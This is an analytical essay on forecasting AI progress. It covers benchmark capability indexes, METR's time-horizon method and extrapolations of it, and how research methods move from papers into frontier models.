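### Which problems an index solves

An index largely solves the problem of comparing models that took different tests. It also reduces the damage from a leaked or faulty benchmark, since each is only one of dozens. It is often least precise for the best current model, which matters most for the trend, because most tests are nearly saturated at that level. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of the index, in which a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies a capability of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% implies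 176, give or take 4.

The choice of start date affects the trend in an index as much as the trend in a single benchmark. In Ho and colleagues' data, the trend is 0.55 units a year for the whole period and 0.69 since April 2024. Over six years, the difference adds up to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* analyzes Anthropic's internal version of the index and reports that recent growth was 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as earlier growth, depending on where the analyst places the break between the two periods.

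Epoch AI's current trend also depends on only 13 record-setting reasoning models, some of which beat the previous record only slightly. o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point, although the interval around each score is more than 3 points wide. When scores are this noisy, some records are due to luck, and more frequent releases create more chances for a lucky record. Epoch AI therefore repeated its April analysis with daily values interpolated between records, and with only the main numbered releases from three companies, and its conclusions held.

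New tests cause a subtler distortion, because designers often look for questions that current models fail. For example, two equally capable models might each answer half of a large pool of questions correctly, with independent mistakes. If a designer keeps only the questions that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% on the finished test and the second scores 50%. If the second model came out six months later, the gap would look like a large gain in ability.

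An index built from such tests has the same distortion. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. The weights are also partly arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

Developers can also train for the tests, which raises scores more than general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Epoch limits selective reporting by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but that doesn't help if a model was trained for the test or on its questions. If many developers train for the same group of benchmarks, or if old questions leak into everyone's training data, the errors all push the index in the same direction, so averaging can't remove them.

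Even honest specialisation is hard to fit into one number. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and several did worse on GeoBench, a test with images. The problem is greater when models are compared with people. Most people find ARC-AGI easy but can only guess at PhD-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore uses four skills instead of one. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but they can't be used to measure long-term trends, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*.

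Changes in testing budgets and software also affect an index. OpenAI's o3-mini had two published scores on FrontierMath, one of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that extra computation, tools or voting among many answers could explain the gap. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing only the software around the model shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Where a model had several scores from different set-ups, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but if developers spend more on each test every year, part of the trend will reflect that spending.

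The hardest problem at five to seven years is interpreting a future index score. A score of 170 at the start of 2027 would reach 254 by the start of 2033 if it grew 14 points a year, but only 206 if it grew 6 points a year. On a test with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 254 would score 99.98% and a model at 206 would score 97%. Almost no existing test could distinguish the two. Yet when Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship held, the models would be nearly ten doublings apart, and the stronger one could complete tasks hundreds of times as long as the weaker one could.

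## Extending the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI in terms of a skilled worker's time. This is easier to picture than an index score of 254, because most people have some idea of what a skilled worker gets done in a week. According to *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay in the AI news publication Transformer, the AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

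### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. Time skilled people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. If METR has no usable times for a task, researchers estimate its length.
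2. Run the agents. METR gives a model tools and the same instructions as the people, then has it attempt each task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a curve of success against the logarithm of task length.
4. Read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
5. Plot the logarithm of each frontier model's 50% horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

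The tasks range from picking out a shell script from four file names (3 seconds) to fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and making a stock-trading program run much faster on graphics chips (8 hours). The curve in step 3 is:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped function that capability indexes use.

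Suppose *h* is two hours and β is 0.86. The model then has a 77% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 24 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. The similar doubling times support the trend less than they seem to, because both horizons are calculated from the same curve, which has only two parameters. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because the whole curve becomes flatter.

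METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread it as meaning that a model can work unaided for two hours, but agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person.

A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. When GPT-5's measured horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

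### Three versions of the trend

| Version | Tasks | Doubling time | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 170 | 207 days (6.8 months), 2019–2025 | 110 minutes |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | 131 days (4.3 months), since 2023 | 5.3 hours |
| November 2026 report | New, harder set | About 3.6 months | 27 hours |

The first row comes from the paper's later revision, which includes OpenAI's o3. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, so o3's 110 minutes was a 3,300-fold increase in about six years.

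Version 1.1 didn't change the long-run trend. When METR combined the new results with its old estimates for models from before 2023, the doubling time was still about 196 days. Growth was faster only over recent periods, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found a similar pattern on the original test, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

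As the expanded test neared saturation, METR's estimates became very imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore used harder tasks in METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The report also covers tasks that call for judgment, where progress is harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. Its title overstates the result, since 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days.

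The 27-hour figure isn't directly comparable with the older series. If the record had doubled every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have reached about 46 hours by September. A real slowdown could explain the difference, but more likely version 1.1 overestimated horizons near its limit or the new tasks are harder for AI than their lengths suggest.

In January, Cotra gave a median forecast of a 24-hour record on software tasks by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In March, after the Claude Opus 4.6 result, Cotra decided that this forecast was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to the original median after all, although it came from a different test.

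### Extending the trend from 27 hours

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is:

27 × 2^(m/d) hours

| Doubling time | November 2031 | November 2033 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3.6 months | 2.8 million hours (1,400 work-years) | 285 million hours (143,000 work-years) |
| 131 days | 420,000 hours (210 work-years) | 20 million hours (10,000 work-years) |
| 7 months | 10,300 hours (5 work-years) | 111,000 hours (55 work-years) |

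A work-year here is 2,000 hours. The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 270 after five years and about 2,600 after seven.

The larger figures don't correspond to anything METR could measure. A 1,400-year job would need a team, such as 280 people working for five years. But METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split into independent parts. It would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A team of 280 has already split up much of its work, so its total hours are a poor guide to the length of any single task.

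Even the five work-years in the last row are far beyond the evidence. They are more than 300 times as long as the longest task in version 1.1, which was at most 30 hours.

It is more useful to ask when the trend passes lengths that mean something for one person:

| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
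| One work-year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | May 2030 | August 2033 |

Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27-hour tasks, AI would now reach that point in mid-2028 even at the old rate, with task length doubling every seven months.

If either trend continues, by the early 2030s task length will no longer stop AI from completing software tasks that one person could do and a computer could check. That is about as much as the 2.8 million hours can support, and distinguishing 1,400 work-years from 140 wouldn't help a forecaster. The prediction also doesn't cover work that is hard to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data from inside AI companies, which show much shorter horizons on real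 work.

### Will the doubling time stay the same?

Both tables assume a constant doubling time. As with index scores, small departures from that assumption are almost invisible at first. In the next table, the first doubling takes 3.6 months in every row:

| Each later doubling takes | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% less time than the one before | 390 hours | No limit | No limit |
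| The same time | 270 hours | 27,600 hours | 2.8 million hours |
| 10% more time than the one before | 220 hours | 4,200 hours | 34,000 hours |

After one year, the top and bottom rows differ by less than a factor of two, which is within the usual uncertainty for a single model. In the top row, the doubling times never add up to more than 36 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. An infinite horizon would mean the model succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length.

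Past data doesn't show which row is right. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the version 1.1 data and finds that they match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR prefers an exponential because it fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). It also rejects an S-shaped curve, because growth hasn't slowed yet and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to fit a ceiling, but there could still be one.

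**The case for a steady exponential.** The trend has lasted through large changes in how developers train models, including the arrival of reasoning models. A simple mechanism could also produce it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether an agent's success rate decays with task length the way a radioactive substance decays with time. If an agent has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute a task would take a human, halving that chance doubles the agent's horizon. Error rates that fall by a constant percentage each year would therefore make the horizon grow exponentially. This matches the data only roughly, because a fixed failure rate implies that the 80% horizon is about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues measured a gap of four to six times.

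The length of tasks AI can complete could grow faster than steady doubling, because some skills apply to tasks of any length. An agent that can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them may need few new abilities to go from a one-month task to a two-month one. People can work on a project for years, and an AI that matched them at every task length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

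The shorter doubling times since 2023 fit this view, but the latest estimate of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for the period since 2024. The two estimates come from different tests, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown.

A related measure did exceed its forecast. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to estimate time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra was close to the limit of that test too, but even its lower end is above the 2028 forecast.

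*METR Time Horizons*, written soon after version 1.1 came out, puts growth in task length since 2024 at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR was still reporting growth of about tenfold a year in November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

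Longer tasks may also be harder to train on. Ten hours of six-minute attempts give a model a hundred results to learn from, while one ten-hour attempt gives it only one. Feedback on partial progress would help, but someone has to design it.

A third possibility is that developers have achieved longer horizons by spending more on each attempt, which can't continue forever. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this as the main explanation. One reader suggests comparing how quickly inference costs and horizons double. If the horizon doubles while the cost per task rises by half, AI is getting cheaper relative to a person doing the same task, and spending per task can keep growing for some time. If costs double faster than the horizon, the trend will eventually become too expensive to continue.

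A forecaster has no strong reason to rule out any of these curves, and the choice between them affects the forecast more than better measurements of today's models could. A reasonable forecast gives each curve some probability and updates those probabilities as new doublings occur. One more year won't settle which curve is right, but by late 2029 the bottom two rows of the table will differ by a factor of nearly seven, and the top row will have no limit.

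### How much measurement errors matter

If an error doubles every model's time horizon, each predicted date moves by only one doubling time, 3.6 months on the fast trend and seven months on the slow one. Errors that affect old and new models differently are worse because they change the slope of the trend.

In March 2026 Alexander Barry, a researcher at METR, tested how far other reasonable analyses would change the results. The choice of tasks mattered most and could often halve or double a horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 was especially sensitive because it was so close to the test's limit:

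- Other success curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning tasks, on which it had done very well, caused nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.
- Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

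Barry also found that succeeding at more tasks could lower a model's score. When he counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve, and without them it could fall more steeply.

Most of these changes shorten the newest horizons more than the old ones, so they would slow the trend slightly. The record doubled 7.7 times between GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Cutting only the 12-hour figure by 35% removes about 0.6 of a doubling, or 8% of the growth.

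*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar result with a different method. METR treats each task's human time as exact, while the reanalysis allows for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people completed, and task lengths that researchers had estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

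METR hasn't published the data needed to test for one possible bias. If the strongest people tended to attempt the hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. Barry describes the opposite error. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose lengths are overestimated, which would make the trend look too steep.

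The doubling time is "robust" only in a narrow sense. It hardly changes when analysts vary how they treat the human completion times, but it falls from 196 days to 89 days when they measure the trend since 2024 instead of since 2019. For a forecast of 2032, the choice of period matters far more than the treatment of human times.

### Is each doubling equally hard?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests an assumption built into METR's curve, that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing a straight line relating difficulty to the log of task length with a flexible curve. The flexible curve predicted held-out results better.

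They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This could have produced a burst of apparent progress as models crossed the flat stretch, but it doesn't explain the recent speed-up. In METR's version 1.1 results, the record rose from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in nearly two years, doubling about every 5.7 months. It then rose to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 3.7 months, entirely beyond the flat stretch. Progress in 2023 and 2024 may have been slower than it looked, which would make the later acceleration larger.

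Nobody has measured how difficulty rises with length for tasks that take months, which is a concern for long forecasts. Time horizons would jump if difficulty again rose little over that range, but a steep rise could slow their growth for years even if models kept improving at the same rate.

### The tasks and the people METR timed

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can score, whereas most jobs involve other people, vague goals and results that nobody can check automatically. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the difference by rating their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. METR therefore argues that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing the trend. The evidence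 supports this only over the range the researchers tested, which excluded tasks too messy for software to score.

Critics also question METR's use of people who were skilled but new to each project, since people who know a project can work much faster. On some real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

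METR accepts the point and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. To forecast when AI can replace an experienced employee, one can make a rough correction by dividing the horizon by 5 to 18. This reduces a 27-hour horizon to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours and delays every date by 8 to 15 months on the fast trend, or 16 to 29 months on the slow one. The correction assumes a constant gap between newcomers and experienced employees, but the gap might shrink on a project lasting years, because newcomers would have time to learn the code.

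### Other kinds of work

In 2025, METR applied the method to nine other benchmarks, covering science, mathematics, video, robotics, computer use and self-driving. *Jolting hypothesis confirmed* (2025) quotes a median doubling time of about four months, with a range from 2.5 to 17 months. The horizons differed more than a hundredfold across benchmarks. They were an hour or more on many reasoning and coding tests, but about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its graphical interface.

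*WeirdML time horizons*, a similar analysis of one machine-learning benchmark, found that time horizons doubled about every five months, but it used language models' guesses for all the human completion times. The author's own estimates for three tasks suggest that these guesses were too high, especially for the most demanding score levels. The author trusts the trend more than the horizons themselves, but if the guesses exaggerate the times for the hardest levels most, the trend is also too steep.

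The critic in Transformer argues that these exponentials don't independently confirm one another, because many of the other benchmarks also use guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies tune their models for all of them. This is a fair objection to counting the exponentials as nine separate pieces of evidence, but it doesn't explain the large differences between them, which matter more to a forecaster interested in something other than software.

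Timing people in more fields could give researchers better evidence, but it is slow and expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating human times from the pattern of models' successes and failures, after calibrating the estimates on tasks with known times. This would make it much cheaper to cover new fields, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for AI take people a long time, which a forecaster would want to test. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and treats them as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model.

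A forecast for another field therefore needs its own starting point and doubling time. If AI's time horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software but grows at the same rate, AI will trail there by two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or by nearly four if it doubles every seven months. If progress in the field is also slow, a horizon that starts at two minutes and doubles every 17 months would reach only about one hour by late 2033.

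## Reading the research pipeline for capabilities not yet on any trend line

In early 2022, developers weren't yet training frontier models to reason step by step, so no trend in test scores could include the gains this would bring. A forecaster looking for the next such change has to read papers, prototypes and reports of unreleased models. The work has five steps:

1. List the methods that might produce the ability, including rivals to the most popular one.
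2. Find the best demonstration of each. Note the size of the model, the cost and what the researchers compared it with.
3. Check whether another team has reproduced the gain, and whether it grows or shrinks in larger models.
4. Use past delays to estimate how long the method would take to reach frontier models.
5. Assign a probability. Multiply the chance that the method works at frontier scale by the chance that, if it works, developers adopt it before the target date. A 30% chance of working and an 80% chance of arriving in time give 24%.

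### How long successful methods took

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues trained a model on its own step-by-step reasoning, keeping only the attempts that led to right answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) rewarded a system according to people's choices between pairs of its attempts, a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) brought "mixture of experts" to large language models. In this design, only some parts of the network process each token, so a model can have more weights without more computation per token.

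A more recent case is Muon, an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training). Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, date Muon to 2024 and name Kimi K2, a leading open-weight model from 2025, as a notable early example of its use.

| Method | First paper | Early use in a leading model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-1, June 2018 | 1 year |
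| Muon | 2024 | Kimi K2, 2025 | About 1 year |
| Trained step-by-step reasoning | March 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 2.5 years |
| RLHF | June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 4.6 years |
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 7.1 years |

Four of the five delays are shorter than six years, so a method that appears in 2026 and turns out to work would probably reach frontier models by the end of 2032.

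The delay for mixtures of experts depends on which dates are used. It is 33 years if counted from 1991, when researchers proposed the idea, but four if counted to the Switch Transformer, a research model Google had built by January 2021. The 2017 RLHF experiments used video games and simulated robots, so a forecaster looking for better chatbots could easily have overlooked them.

### Why most methods never spread

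All five methods in the table succeeded, but most proposed methods don't. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed improvements to the transformer in shared code and found that most didn't meaningfully help. Poor reimplementation could also explain this result, so they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. The six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

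Newer proposals have done no better. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Six beat the standard design by more than the usual variation between runs, but only two of those gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. One of those two changes then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters, leaving one success in 19, or about 5%.

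Even that success, a change called Softpick, is uncertain. Comparing three Softpick runs directly with three ordinary ones gives a p-value of 0.0053, which rises to about 0.10 after the same correction. On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each method, so they may have rejected some good ones. QK-Norm missed their strict threshold, yet Alibaba uses it in its Qwen3 models. A success rate of 5–10% is a reasonable starting point for a single published change to a model's design, but it could be quite wrong for other kinds of research.

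Weak baselines explain many of the disappointments. Inventors of new optimisers typically claim that they make training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that changing one setting in a commonly used baseline could make it up to twice as fast, enough to erase the claimed advantage. The best new optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned baseline on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

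The problem is wider than language models. JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* describes a comparison of 81 algorithms for pruning, which removes unneeded connections from a neural network. The inventors all claimed some kind of superiority, but the comparison showed no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. In another study, six of seven neural recommendation systems failed to beat much simpler, older methods once researchers had tuned the older ones properly.

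The transformer shows why the third step covers scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. By extrapolation, its advantage was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. That last figure is rough because the models tested were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, but the transformer's advantage grew with scale, unlike the optimisers' advantage, which shrank.

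Gains from different methods also overlap, so a forecaster can't estimate the combined effect of several promising papers by multiplying their reported gains. Multiplying the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the methods together improved on it 7.9-fold.

### Technology readiness levels

NASA's nine technology readiness levels are a standard way for engineers to describe how far a technology is from use. They run from the observation of basic principles (level 1) to a system proven in operation (level 9). Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, combine several adaptations of these levels for AI. On their scale, a method that beats baselines on public benchmarks is at level 3. It reaches level 5 when it works on real data from the intended use, level 7 when it runs as a pilot in the real setting, and level 9 only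 after sustained operation, with monitoring for declining performance.

Most machine-learning papers get a method to about technology readiness level 3. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) treats a system as no more ready than its least ready part, so an agent that combines a mature web browser with an experimental memory counts as experimental.

A readiness level means little unless we know how general the system should be. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) therefore plotted readiness against generality in *AI Watch*, a European Commission report. They put virtual assistants that answer set questions in one field at level 9, and spoken assistants such as Siri and Alexa at levels 7 to 9. Assistants that could hold professional conversations on any topic, understand irony and anticipate a user's needs were at levels 1 to 3.

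OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It didn't anticipate anyone's needs, but it could discuss almost any topic, and millions of people were soon using it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had noted that open-ended assistants might advance quickly because of heavy investment, but they read a steep drop on their charts, like the one between spoken and open-ended assistants, as a sign that there could be a long way to go. On a separate chart, they had rated language models highly for language tasks, so the part that assistants were missing was already close to ready in language models.

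Readiness levels are therefore a poor guide to speed, but they can help in writing a resolution rule. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) counts a technology as arrived once it is on sale or reaches level 8, meaning that someone has built a complete system and qualified it through tests.

### Predicting research with statistics and language models

A forecaster can look for patterns across thousands of papers. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) turned 143,000 AI papers into a network of 64,719 concepts, linking two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. It then tested ten methods for predicting which unlinked pairs researchers would connect one, three or five years later.

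The best methods scored up to 0.93 on a measure called AUC. A method with that score ranks a random pair that researchers later connected above a random pair that they didn't 93% of the time. Even so, most of the pairs it flags could be wrong, because only 1–3% of all pairs became connected. If the share were 2%, a method with this AUC might flag 79% of the future connections along with 10% of all the other pairs, and only about one flagged pair in seven would be right.

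More importantly, the network predicts what researchers will study, not what will work. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) gets closer by predicting the impact of new combinations of ideas, with an AUC above 0.9 in most experiments. But it measures impact by citations, and researchers also cite methods that never reach a frontier model.

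Researchers can ask language models directly which ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing without training for the task. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with access to older papers, got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right. It also beat panels of five experts by 64.4% to 48.9% on 45 pairs about language processing, a difference of only seven pairs. On unpublished projects, its accuracy was 63.6%.

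Newer models can make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five such models to predict how 269 changes would affect the scores of small machine-learning systems. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the real results. All five models underestimated large effects. Performance varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's predictions, for example, shared 81% of their variation with the results on one task and 2% on another.

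All these tests compare specific ideas that somebody has already written down. CUSP, a benchmark that Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, introduced, is closer to what a forecaster does. It covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, in eight fields including AI, and has four kinds of question. Six models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4, answered questions about advances that came after their training data ended:

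| Question | Score from guessing | Scores of the six models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | 50% | 45–53% |
| Which of four approaches will succeed? | 25% | 43–79% |
| What approach would you propose? | – | 3.3–5.0 out of 10 |
| When will it happen? | – | 5–36 months too late, on average |

The models were good at recognising a plausible approach but very poor at judging whether a result would arrive. Always answering no would have scored 57% on the first question, though that figure isn't strictly comparable because the researchers corrected the models' scores for any tendency to favour yes or no. On yes-or-no questions about 100 AI advances, people given the same background information as GPT-4o got 73% right, compared with 52.5% for the model. However, GPT-4o was an old model by then, and the participants answered after many of the events had happened, so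 some may have partly remembered the results.

The scores are near chance partly because the questions are so narrow. One is whether a method will show that a particular kind of opioid drug strengthens pain relief in mice without certain side effects. A model could correctly predict the general direction of pain research and still get that question wrong.

The lateness is also hard to interpret, because the test includes only advances that had arrived by March 2026. Similar advances that took longer, or never came, are missing, so even an unbiased forecaster would seem to predict too late. One question about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026, when the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted, but one question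 can't establish a general bias.

For now, a language model is more useful for ranking a list of candidate methods than for dating a breakthrough.

### Secrecy, unreleased models and surprises

The best evidence about a method may be in a company's internal records. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to rank new experiments by how well they would work. Giving it records of past experiments raised the average correlation between its rankings and the real results from 0.51 to 0.77 across five research settings. In one setting they tested 13 models, and the worst model with records beat the best model without them. Frontier developers have far more of these records than outsiders do, so they can probably forecast their own research better.

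Outsiders also can't tell what developers have adopted. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's design, size and training method. When papers on a promising method stop appearing, the method may have failed, or companies may have started using it and stopped publishing.

Unreleased models offer some evidence in the other direction. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it published the proofs. Any skilled mathematician could check them, so the result was strong evidence of the ability even though the method was secret. A benchmark score that only the company can check is weaker evidence, and an employee's remark is weaker still. In each case, the forecaster should ask how many attempts the model made, what they cost and how much people helped. The forecast question should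 also state whether unreleased models count.

Expensive demonstrations can be especially informative about the early 2030s. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $15,000 in eight. Their examples of costly current feats include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. If costs keep falling this fast, forecasters can treat such feats as a preview of what ordinary users will be able to afford in 2032.

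Some discoveries aren't in the pipeline yet. Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts, such as completely new network designs, nearly impossible to predict. A list of every method published by September 2018, six years before the first reasoning model, would have included the transformer, RLHF and mixture of experts, but not *STaR*, which appeared more than three years later. It would also have included thousands of methods that never became important. Since some methods take only a year to spread, the most important one of 2032 might not appear until 2031. A forecast should therefore reserve some probability for methods that haven't been published yet.

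### Two candidates in 2026

**Learning after deployment.** A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so it doesn't learn from its work as an employee would. Genewein and colleagues list this ability, called continual learning, among the missing ingredients for human-level AI. They class it as an extension of current methods and say a large research community is already working on it at frontier scale.

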